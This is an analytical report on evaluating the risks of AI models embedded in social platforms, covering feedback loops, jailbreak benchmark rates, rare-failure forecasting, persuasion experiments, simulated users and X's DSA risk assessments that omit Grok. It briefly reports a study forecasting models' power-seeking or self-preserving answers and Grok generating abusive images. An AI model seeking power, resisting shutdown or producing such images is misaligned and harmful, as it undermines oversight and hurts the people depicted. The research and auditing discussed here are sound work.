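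The new ranker learns the correct rates from the old data, so θ is 0.2 and it predicts 70% for group A. After release, 75% of group A watch. The company retrains on the new data and predicts 75%, but then 76.25% watch. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the true rate meet at about 76.7%, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. In this example, though, the model with the lowest performative risk is a different one, which predicts 90% for group A.

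| Ranker | Predicted rate, group A | True rate after release, group A | Average squared error after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Retrained until stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Lowest performative risk | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The first ranker's average squared error was 0.21 on the old data. The error was lower after release and fell with every step down the table, while the share of group A who watch betting videos rose from 70% to 80%. The rankers became more accurate partly by making people more predictable. If the company had counted betting instead of prediction errors, the test on old data would have underestimated the problem from the start. A platform-wide average wouldn't have shown the problem, because group B's viewing fell as fast as group A's rose and the total stayed at 50%.

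How large can the gap between test and reality be? Perdomo and colleagues define a sensitivity, ε, which limits how much the data can change for a given change in the model. They measure the change in the data by the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other. It follows from their definitions that the gap is at most

*L* × ε × (distance between the old and new model),

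where *L* is how strongly the loss responds to a change in the data. The gap is small if people hardly react to the model, or if the new version behaves much like the old one. A modest update to a spelling corrector meets both conditions. The gap can be large when a platform launches a new kind of feature that people copy from each other, build habits around or try to exploit. Those launches are presumably the ones that most need an ad hoc risk assessment, and they are also the ones for which the old data are least informative.

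A company can't use the formula to calculate the gap before release without a value for ε. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the company doesn't know how the data depend on the model. A small trial can help estimate ε, but a trial with 1% of users will miss reactions that begin only when most of a person's friends have the feature.

Retraining sometimes repairs the damage on its own. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if ε is below γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. If any of their conditions fails, retraining may never converge. To adapt one of their toy examples, suppose spammers all drop a trick whenever the platform's model estimates that at least half of them use it, and all return to it whenever the estimate is lower. If the model is retrained each time on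 what the spammers have just done, it alternates forever between estimating that all of them use the trick and that none do.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more general result for algorithms that learn continuously and whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Any such algorithm converges to stability, however the data depend on the model. Since the spam example has no single stable model, stability there has to mean a mixture of several. The result shows that feedback does not always run out of control, but a stable model can still cause harm. The stable ranker in the video example had raised betting in group A by nearly seven percentage points, and retraining would have left it unchanged.

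The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when the company releases it. But someone who picked up a betting habit in March may keep it after the ranker changes in April. The theory is probably too optimistic about lasting harms like this.

### Meta's link between chats and feeds

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the content and ads they see. For example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots (Meta, 2025). The change applies only to people who use Meta AI, but they can't opt out, according to Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025).

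The policy has several limits. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Fortune (2025) reported that conversations from before 16 December are excluded and that the policy would not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, "at least initially". Meta said the change would apply in "most regions" and that it hoped to extend it everywhere. WhatsApp chats affect a person's other accounts only if the person has linked WhatsApp to them in Meta's Accounts Center. Meta also said it doesn't use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. The announcement contains no such promise about posts and reels, so a conversation about dieting might still affect a user's feed.

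Instagram's revised privacy policy also lets Meta personalise the AI with data from across its products (Naidu, 2025, *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). In June 2026 Meta said it would add data on what people do on other companies' sites and apps, such as the games they play and the purchases they make. Meta already received this data for advertising (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta will use off-site activity to customize feed and AI responses*). The change was due to begin the next month in the US and several other countries, and people can turn off the personalisation but not the collection, according to Gangwar (2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*).

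Together these changes make a loop possible. A man asks the assistant about sports betting, his feed shows him more betting, and he goes back to the assistant with more questions. If each chat leads to *k* more on average, one original chat becomes 1/(1 − *k*) chats in total. That is two chats when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. At 1 or above, the number grows until he loses interest or somebody intervenes. Meta didn't say in its announcement how much a chat changes a feed, so *k* could well be close to zero. Measuring it would require testing the assistant and the recommender together.

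### Central fixes, filters and rollback

This arithmetic can also work in a platform's favour. The owner of one model can correct a misconception once for everyone, whereas a million separate advisers with the same misconception would need a million corrections. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous answers reduces 1,000 a day to 10. Fast rollback, or returning to the previous version, limits how long a fault lasts. At 1,000 dangerous answers a day, a fault harms about 83 people if the company reverses it after two hours, compared with 30,000 if it stays for a month.

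Moderation can also stop the growth in the ranking example. If moderators remove one in six angry posts at every update, the removals exactly cancel the 20% advantage, and the share stays at 1%. If they remove only one in ten, the share after twenty updates is 4.5%, compared with 28% without moderation.

This argument is a strong reason not to treat reach as a danger in itself. A large platform with good monitoring could be safer than a hundred small services that nobody watches. But each of these remedies depends on a condition that may not hold. The filter's 99% has to apply to the answers the model gets wrong, and a filter that relies on a similar model may miss the same cases. A central fix can also introduce a new error for everyone at once. A rollback can start only after somebody notices the fault, which takes minutes if the assistant starts insulting people but could take years if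 it slightly misstates the risks of a medicine.

Some harm also remains after the fix. Hacker and colleagues argue that apologies and model updates cannot undo the "corrosive effects" of systematic exclusion. The ranking example has a milder form of this problem. If the company removes the 20% advantage after twenty updates, the angry posts stay at 28%. Bringing them back to 1% with a 10% penalty at each update would take about 35 more updates.

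## Tests before release: the model alone, with users and in simulated platforms

A company gains a lot by finding a fault before release if fixing it later would leave part of the harm in place. It can test the model by itself, study how people respond to it, or run it on an artificial platform with simulated users. Developers mostly publish tests of the model by itself, with little of the platform around it.

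### The model alone

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. In red teaming, people or other models try to make the model fail. Developers use both before a release and publish results in a system card or model card, which describes what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests.

EU rules encourage this focus on the model. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's code for general-purpose AI, applies to developers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems" (the products that contain the models). It includes a principle of contextual assessment, but the developer still starts from the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess the Code's four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, and keep adding safeguards until they judge the risk acceptable.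 A test of the model alone can show whether it will write a manipulative message, but not how many people will read it or whether they will believe it.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a model that Meta released in July to run Meta AI. Outside developers can also call the model from their own software through an API. On a benchmark of attempts to get forbidden answers, 0.5% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 25.2% for the previous model in Meta AI. Estimating the number of harmful answers from this rate would require knowing how often Meta AI's users make such attempts, which a benchmark can't measure.

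Meta centred its assessment on the API, where developers can connect the model to the widest range of tools. It treated the result as a "conservative upper bound" on the added risk in all its products, including Meta AI. This bound is reasonable for weapons and hacking, because someone who could misuse the model in a WhatsApp chat could probably do more damage through the API. It doesn't hold for harms that grow with the audience, because an API account doesn't come with billions of daily users or a feed that learns from their conversations.

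The same document's contents list has headings for hallucination, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but none for feeds, reach or political manipulation. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on the previous model, Meta judged the residual risk (what it says remains after its safeguards) acceptable for use within Meta AI. That judgement covers the same three areas, so it does not address elections or bullying.

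xAI, which has also published as SpaceXAI, started from a lower base. Fortune (2025) reported that it had released Grok 4 that July without disclosing any safety testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, does have a section on harmful manipulation. The safety domains listed in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* include hacking, biology, mental health and "behaviors", but not manipulation by name. When SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* came out, the company still planned to add that model to X "at a later date", so the results describe Grok 4.5 before it had an audience there.

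xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) gives Grok's public availability on X as an example of real-world evaluation, and describes how the company monitors Grok's conversations there and responds to risks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) gives a fair reason to want such evidence, which is that a developer can hardly anticipate everything the public will do with a model. But this evidence arrives after release, so it can't inform the decision to release.

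Even a test inside one of the company's own products can be misleading if the results are applied to another. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, found that the public @grok account had weaker content rules than the Grok app and tolerated more abuse and conspiracy theories. Testing only the app would have made the account look safer than it was.

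The same caution applies to Google. Meta ran its benchmark of forbidden requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's API, and 51% of the attempts succeeded. In Google Search, Gemini works under different instructions and possibly behind further filters, so the attempts could succeed much less often there. The API result is a reason to test Gemini in Search, but it can't replace that test.

### What a clean test proves

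The bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, after *n* prompts without a failure, has a short derivation. Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of prompts. The chance that it gets through *n* independent prompts without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

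After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A company needs about three million clean trials to lower this upper bound to one in a million. One failure in those three million trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, or roughly one in 640,000.

The rule also assumes that the 3,000 trials are independent, but a test set often contains many versions of the same question. If it has 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten alike, the test has only 300 independent trials and the bound is one in 100. The rule further assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half, the bound doubles. The prompts also have to resemble what users will ask, so a red-teaming exercise that finds no failures gives no such bound for ordinary use.

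### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Three million trials are expensive, and most evaluation sets have only hundreds or thousands of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each prompt. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one try may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on another. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It shows how likely the model was to fail on a prompt it passed, which an ordinary pass/fail test doesn't record.

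Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and found that the highest expected score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

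In a simplified example with invented numbers, the worst prompt in a typical hundred has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in a typical thousand has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
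| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

According to the forecast, a million users' prompts will probably include one that produces a failure about once in every fifteen attempts. But a tester who tried each of the thousand prompts once would almost certainly see no failure and might conclude that the model was safe.

The researchers tried this on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their test sizes, the forecast for the single worst prompt was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimating the risk can lead a company to release something dangerous.

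They also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular product. The forecast probability for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average. This test is closer to a platform's situation, because a platform writes its own system prompt for a model that someone else may have tested with a different one.

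A factor of ten is a good margin for a failure that the test never produced, though it would be wide for most purposes. The distance of the extrapolation is harder to accept, because the longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude and going from a thousand test prompts to a billion a day takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they couldn't check it without generating the billion prompts.

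The method handles growth in the number of prompts well, but not changes in what people ask for, because it assumes that the test prompts and users' later prompts come from the same distribution. A company can get close to this for an updated chatbot by testing it with last month's conversations. A new feature has no earlier conversations to test with, and people may change what they ask once it is public, as the theory of performative prediction describes.

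### Experiments with people

A benchmark can't measure whether an assistant can change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. They had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a position from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

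In the average condition, a conversation of about nine minutes moved opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved it by an estimated 15.9 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Filling the conversation with factual claims increased persuasion far more but reduced accuracy. About 30% of the claims in the most persuasive setup were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

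*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human persuaders. The study had 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and the median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Much of the advantage came from speed and volume. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

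The effect was much smaller when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI got people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, about three times what canvassers achieved, but neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

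These are good estimates of how a conversation affects the person who has it. The researchers assigned conversations at random, which makes the comparison fair but removes the recommender's influence on who has one, so the estimates can't be used to predict who will.

A weaker form of persuasion can shift average opinion more than a stronger one if it reaches more people. Suppose 2% of a platform's users have a long political conversation with its assistant, and each moves by 12.9 points. Average opinion across the platform shifts by 0.26 points. If the assistant also posts public replies that the feed shows to 60% of users, and these move each reader by only half a point, they shift the average by 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does.

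Public replies may well persuade some readers. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word written message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. On X, one user's question to @grok can produce a reply that thousands of others read. But the participants were paid to read the message, whereas people on a feed can scroll past a reply, so half a point could easily be too high.

Persuasion also depends on the audience. In the 2025 experiments, the average condition moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 overall. A feed that shows political replies mainly to people who already agree would therefore change fewer minds than the experiments suggest, and one that shows them to opponents could change more. The experiments also balanced the political positions the models argued for, whereas an embedded model with a slight lean would push everyone in the same direction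 every day. Because participants had one conversation and then months without another, the experiments don't show whether such small pushes add up or wear off.

### Platforms with simulated users

None of these tests includes a feed that reacts to its users, but a simulation in which language models act as users can include one. The program shows each simulated user some posts, prompts it to choose an action, and updates the platform accordingly. *PolicySim* (2026) describes one such system, whose stated purpose is to assess a platform's policies before deployment.

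In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, basing their profiles on an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow each other. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't follow. After 10,000 steps, about 92% of follow links connected users in the same political camp, and 10% of the posts had received 90% of the reposts. Users with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers, though the correlation was weak (0.11 on average) and almost absent in one of the five runs.

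The researchers then tried six changes, each in a more extreme form than a real company would accept. Showing the strangers' posts in chronological order instead of by popularity spread attention much more evenly, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But it also strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. Favouring empathetic and well-reasoned posts weakened that link and cut the share of follows within a camp to about 87%, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts. Hiding follower counts or user biographies made little difference.

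Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. This is only partly convincing, because half of what everyone saw in the basic version was popular posts from strangers, which amounts to a simple recommender. When they removed the popularity ranking, political sorting persisted, so their conclusion holds for sorting. But the concentration of attention fell sharply, so the ranking was responsible for a good part of it.

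Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger simulation on the position of posts, described in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users, in feeds of 40 posts at a time, and compared an ordinary feed with four ways of promoting reliable news. One of the researchers works at Meta.

| Feed | News actions per user per step | Share of all actions |
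|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Two added, apparently posted by celebrities | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added, at or near the top | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Moving the same two posts to the top increased engagement with news sevenfold. If people respond similarly, a ranker can have a large effect without adding or removing content, and an assessor who checks only the posts will miss that effect.

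Real users might not respond in this way. Li and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment on real people and found that adding news had an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount added. That is better validation than most simulations get, but it covered only the addition of news, and the largest effect in the simulation came from the position of posts in the feed. Each simulated user read all 40 posts as a single block of text, so the preference for posts at the top could partly be a tendency of language models. The feeds also didn't adapt to what users did, so the simulation contained no feedback loop.

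The researchers also dropped simulated users who never did anything. If the five groups started out the same size, this removed about 18% of the users with the ordinary feed and at most 6% of those in each other group. The exclusion probably makes the ordinary feed look more active than it was, so it doesn't explain the large effects. But it leaves out people who only read, who are part of the audience that a risk assessment has to help protect.

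### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Poor validation is common in this field. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies and found that many relied on whether the behaviour looked plausible, or on measures only loosely connected to the mechanism under study. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis". *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram calibrated to real data, notes that an earlier "digital twin" of a social platform was published without any comparison to data from the platform it copied.

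Plausible results are weak evidence that a simulation is realistic, especially when it runs on a language model. These models were trained on research about social media, so a simulated echo chamber may reproduce what that research describes instead of emerging from the simulated users' interactions. Larooij and Törnberg raise this problem, which also applies to their own simulated platform.

When researchers do compare simulated people with real ones, the results are mixed. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of simulated players reproduced human patterns of cooperation, but the individual players didn't behave like individual humans. Systemic risk concerns the population, so the group-level match is relevant, but a match under a platform's current rules doesn't guarantee a match after the rules change, because the change works through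 how individuals react. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) also presents evidence against assuming that simulated populations share the attitudes of the groups they represent.

According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), simulated users often drift towards consensus in discussions where real users would keep arguing. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) mentions that they also have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour. Because developers train language models to be polite and helpful, a population of simulated users will probably make almost any new feature look safer than it is.

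Simulations are still useful. They cost little, harm nobody and can reveal side effects that a designer hadn't considered, such as the stronger influence of extreme users in the chronological feed. A platform could also calibrate a simulation with its own data, which outsiders rarely have. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) argue in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* that simulations should be trusted only if they have been benchmarked against real behaviour. No such behaviour exists for a feature that nobody has used yet, so the best available benchmark is a similar feature from the past.

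### An image-editing button on a public feed

Suppose a social network plans to put a button under every photograph. A user types an instruction, an embedded model edits the picture, and the result appears at once as a public reply. The company expects five million edits a day. The figures in this example are invented.

Some of the risk is visible in the plan before any test, because nobody asks the person in the photograph for permission or reviews the result before it goes public.

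Testing the model alone would quickly show whether it undresses people on request. If it did so for one request in twenty, testers who made 60 requests would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The EU's new ban on systems that make intimate images without consent also gives the company a legal reason to run this test. Testers could also check whether the model edits pictures of children, adds racist symbols or puts a politician at a crime scene. They would need to test the model through the button itself, with the instructions and filters it will have on the feed, because the same model may behave differently in a separate app.

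A study with people could show whether viewers believe a faked photograph of a candidate, and whether a label changes their minds. Researchers would learn little from it about abuse, because no ethics committee is likely to let them ask participants to humiliate strangers, and people who know they are being watched tend to behave better. The study would also leave out the people in the photographs, who would suffer most of the harm, unless researchers recruited them separately.

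A simulated platform could show how a ranker that rewards replies might push edited pictures to the top. But the usual text-based design suits this feature poorly. Li and colleagues had to leave out posts whose images their simulated users couldn't process. Simulated users also tend not to produce abuse, so the designer would have to set the rate of abuse by hand, and the simulation couldn't provide evidence of the actual rate.

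| Harm | Model alone | Study with people | Simulated platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model often makes sexualised edits on request | Would find it | Unlikely to find it | Would miss it |
| The model does so once in 100,000 requests | Needs about 300,000 trials, or a forecast | Would miss it | Would miss it |
| Viewers believe a faked political photograph | Would miss it | Would find it | Weak evidence |
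| The ranker spreads abusive edits widely | Would miss it | Would miss it | Could show how, but not how much |
| Users copy abusive requests from each other | Would miss it | Unlikely to find it | Only if the designer assumes it |
| People stop posting photographs of themselves | Would miss it | Partly, through interviews | Weak evidence |

Users copying one another could affect the number of abusive images more than anything the company learned from testing the model. Suppose the testers try 3,000 abusive requests and the model refuses them all. By the rule of three, it could still comply with one in 1,000. If one edit in 10,000 is an abusive request, the button receives 500 of them a day and produces at most about one abusive image every two days. Suppose a few of these images then spread and other users imitate them, so that abusive requests rise to one edit in twenty. With no change in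 the model, the button now receives 250,000 abusive requests a day and could produce 250 abusive images.

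## Company risk assessments and independent audits under the Digital Services Act

A company that wanted to put such a button on a very large platform in the EU would probably have to assess its risks before release, and again in its next yearly assessment. The published assessments are the main public record of what platforms expect their features to do. Nineteen platforms and search engines published the first batch, together with their audits, in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The institute called them an important step towards transparency. They have an obvious weakness as evidence about an embedded model, because the company decides what to examine, how to score it and, within limits, what to black out.

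### From inherent risk to residual risk

X (2025) set out its method in its third yearly report, which covers July 2024 to June 2025 and rates thirteen risks. The method starts with inherent risk, the risk the service would pose if it had no safeguards. This depends on how probable a harm is and how severe. Severity in turn has three parts:

- **Scope:** how grave the harm is, with extra weight for vulnerable groups.
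- **Scale:** how far the harmful content reaches users in the EU.
- **Remediability:** whether anyone can return the victim to the state they were in before.

X then scores its controls, such as moderation, filters and reporting forms, and multiplies the inherent risk by that score to get the residual risk. High and critical residual risks go into Tier 1, the top priority for further work. Medium risks go into Tier 2 and low ones into Tier 3.

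The published text gives a label for each rating but no scores. Comparing the thirteen verdicts still shows fairly well how the scheme works.

| Inherent risk | Residual risk with "defined" controls | Residual risk with "managed" controls |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High: terrorist content | Medium: illegal hate speech |
| High | Medium: public security, gender-based violence | Low: child sexual abuse material, consumer protection, personal data |
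| Medium | Medium: elections. Low: public health, other fundamental rights | Low: free expression, protection of minors |
| Low | Low: copyright and other intellectual property | (none) |

X calls a control "defined" when it is formalised, documented and repeatable but X is still putting quality assurance in place. It calls a control "managed" when quality assurance is in place and someone regularly maintains the control. Both labels mostly describe how well X has organised its moderation. A well-organised team can still miss most of the harmful posts, and X published no estimate of the share it catches.

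In the table, elections, public health and "other fundamental rights" all combine a medium inherent risk with defined controls, yet elections come out as medium and the other two as low. The scores behind the labels presumably differ, but nobody outside X and the regulators can check.

### One category followed through

For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), X rated the probability as between likely and almost certain, the scope of the harm as very high, and the harm as impossible to remedy. It rated the scale as only moderate, reasoning that such material made up a small share of the reports it received from users. Together these ratings gave a high severity and a high inherent risk. The published version omits the share of user reports, along with most of the other numbers.

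X then assessed its controls. It compares uploads with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images, blocks search terms, and trains moderators to look for offenders, most of whom it suspends immediately and permanently. X rated these controls as "managed", so it rated the residual risk as low and put the category in Tier 3, alongside copyright infringement.

A small change in either of two ratings would have changed X's conclusion about CSAM. If X had rated the same controls as "defined" instead of "managed", the table implies that the residual risk would have been medium. The moderate scale rating mattered about as much. Terrorist content had a similar probability and the same very high scope, and X considered it slightly easier to remedy than CSAM. The main difference was that X rated its scale as high, and terrorist content came out as a critical inherent risk. If the inherent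 risk for CSAM had also been critical, the residual risk would have been medium even with managed controls.

So the low rating depends heavily on user reports, which X concedes are "not a perfect measure" of how common a problem is. They are especially bad for measuring CSAM because people who look for it don't report it, and the children shown may never learn that the material is on X. CSAM's share of all reports also falls when users report more of something else, such as hate speech, which makes CSAM look less common. X's own enforcement figures suggest that CSAM is more common than the rating implies, since child sexual exploitation was among the policies with the most removals and suspensions after X excluded spam.

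X uses those enforcement figures to estimate probability, but they can fall while the risk rises. Suppose users post 10,000 abusive images in one year and moderators remove 8,000. The next year users post 40,000, but the company has cut its staff and removes 6,000. Removals have fallen by a quarter, while the number of images left online has risen from 2,000 to 34,000. An assessor who estimated probability from removals would conclude that abuse had become less likely. X also defines inherent risk as the risk without safeguards, and it is hard to see how a count of what the safeguards caught could measure that.

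X's figures also contain an arithmetic error that should have been caught. In the six months to March 2025, X received more than 335,000 reports of illegal content and upheld over 120,000 of them. It received 1,952 appeals and reversed 363 decisions. X concluded that it overturns only 0.18% of its decisions and took this as a sign of high accuracy. But 363 out of 120,000 is 0.3%. The 0.18 looks more like the proportion of appeals that succeeded, since 363 out of 1,952 is about 0.186, or nearly 19%.

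A decision that nobody appealed may still be wrong. X also overlooks this when it assesses the labels it uses to restrict a post's reach. Users appealed about 2% of these labels and X reversed 1% of those, from which it inferred that about 99% of all the labels were right.

### Looking for Grok

The legible text of the 2025 report never mentions Grok. The features X lists are posts, Community Notes, audio rooms, communities, live video and the paid subscription, and it describes a recommender based on the accounts people follow and the posts they like. The report discusses generative AI under illegal content, CSAM, copyright and gender-based violence, but nearly always as the "general uptake" of tools in the wider world whose output may then reach X.

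This fits *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, in which the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three yearly reports up to then mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, had noted in *Grok Unleashed* in January 2026 that X named generative AI as a risk without mentioning Grok.

Grok's absence is meaningful in only two of the three reports, because the earliest, X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023), dates from September 2023, about two months before X users could try Grok. Companies also send regulators a fuller version than they publish. In the 2025 report, the table of further measures X planned to consider has no legible text under illegal content or fundamental rights, so Grok may appear there. X could also have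 assessed Grok in a separate ad hoc document. None of this explains why the public report leaves out the fact that X had a chatbot.

Whether X had to include Grok in its risk assessment depends on Article 34, which covers the service and its "related systems", a term the Act doesn't define. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, cites recital 84, under which companies should consider all algorithmic systems that may contribute to a risk, and says generative chatbots are obviously algorithmic systems. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok, drawing partly on corporate law, and also concludes that Grok is covered, either as part of X's service or as a related system. Both arguments are convincing for the @grok account, whose answers are posts on X. They are weaker for Grok's separate website and app, which AI Forensics treats as outside the Digital Services Act, although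 users can quickly upload images they make there to X.

X wrote that it enforces its rules on AI-generated content whatever the source, and that its priority is to catch harmful material whether or not AI generated it. On this view, an assessment of CSAM on X already includes any CSAM that Grok produces, and a separate chapter on Grok would add little.

This is partly right, since a moderator should remove an abusive image whoever made it. But it leaves out what happens before the image exists. The model's owner can make it refuse a request, remove the editing function or limit who may use it, and no amount of moderation is equivalent to these measures.

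X's controls are also poorly suited to Grok. Hash matching detects only images that someone has already recorded, so it can't detect an image Grok has just generated. X lists other scanning tools, but much of their description is blacked out. X can suspend a user who asks for an illegal picture, but the account that posts Grok's reply belongs to the company.

The section on gender-based violence comes closest to the subject. X wrote there that a few incidents, "both on and off-platform", had shown that AI tools could lead to more abusive content of this kind, but it didn't describe them. It also admitted that it had no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity, and for that reason it rated these controls as defined and the residual risk as medium. X had spent part of the year connecting its systems to StopNCII.org, which blocks intimate images that victims have registered. But victims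 can register only images they know about, so this doesn't protect them from new images that Grok generates without their knowledge.

Vergnolle also criticises X for treating the protection of minors narrowly, as mainly a matter of users' ages and their access to the platform. X counted 381,592 monthly users under 18 in the EU, or 0.6% of those who log in, and gave this small number as a reason for rating the scale of harm to minors as moderate. The count is unreliable because it depends on the ages users declare, and about 11% of EU account holders have no age on record, roughly eighteen times as many as the known minors. It is also irrelevant to the risk from an image editor, because children without accounts can appear in the photographs people edit.

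X's yearly report stops at June 2025, so it could not have assessed an image feature whose abuse began late that year. Vergnolle contrasts the "low" rating for CSAM with what Grok later produced. The contrast is damning, but part of it is hindsight. By June 2025, X could still have examined the chatbot that already answered people publicly on its platform, and could easily have asked whether later versions would be able to edit photographs.

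### What the companies wrote in 2026

X has since published a fourth report, after the three that Vergnolle counts. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that X now acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but presents this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. By then the Commission had been investigating Grok's own images for months, so this framing is very unlikely to have been an oversight.

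A company can respond to risks from other people's AI tools by detecting, labeling and removing content. If the risk comes from its own model, it can also change or withdraw the product, though this is much more expensive. A company that files its own model under "AI-generated content" can therefore list many reasonable measures but leave out changing or withdrawing the model, which is the most effective one.

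Other companies show a similar pattern. The table combines Scott and Jahangir's findings with passages from the 2025 reports that the European Board for Digital Services (2026) quoted in its yearly overview.

| Company and year of report | Risk it described | Where the AI output comes from |
|---|---|---|
| X, 2026 | Cheaper fake intimate images | Mostly tools elsewhere |
| Instagram, 2025 | "Nudification" tools and AI kissing apps | Tools elsewhere |
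| TikTok, 2025 and 2026 | AI-made sexual abuse images; illegal content that is easier to create | Content that users post |
| AliExpress, 2026 | Fake reviews that are hard to tell from real ones | Content that users post |
| Google, 2025 | AI that gives instructions for abusing or grooming children | A model's answers to a user |
| Google, 2026 | People turning to AI over suicide and self-harm; unhealthy relationships with chatbots | A model's conversations with a user |

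Google is the exception. The new risks it identifies arise in private conversations, where there may be no post for a moderator to remove, so it is at least considering the right kind of harm for an assistant like Gemini. It could be referring to its own chatbot, other companies' chatbots or both. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* likewise found surprisingly little new material on generative AI in the previous round of reports, except in Google's. Where the subject did come up, it was in connection with things like undressing apps and scams that impersonate public figures.

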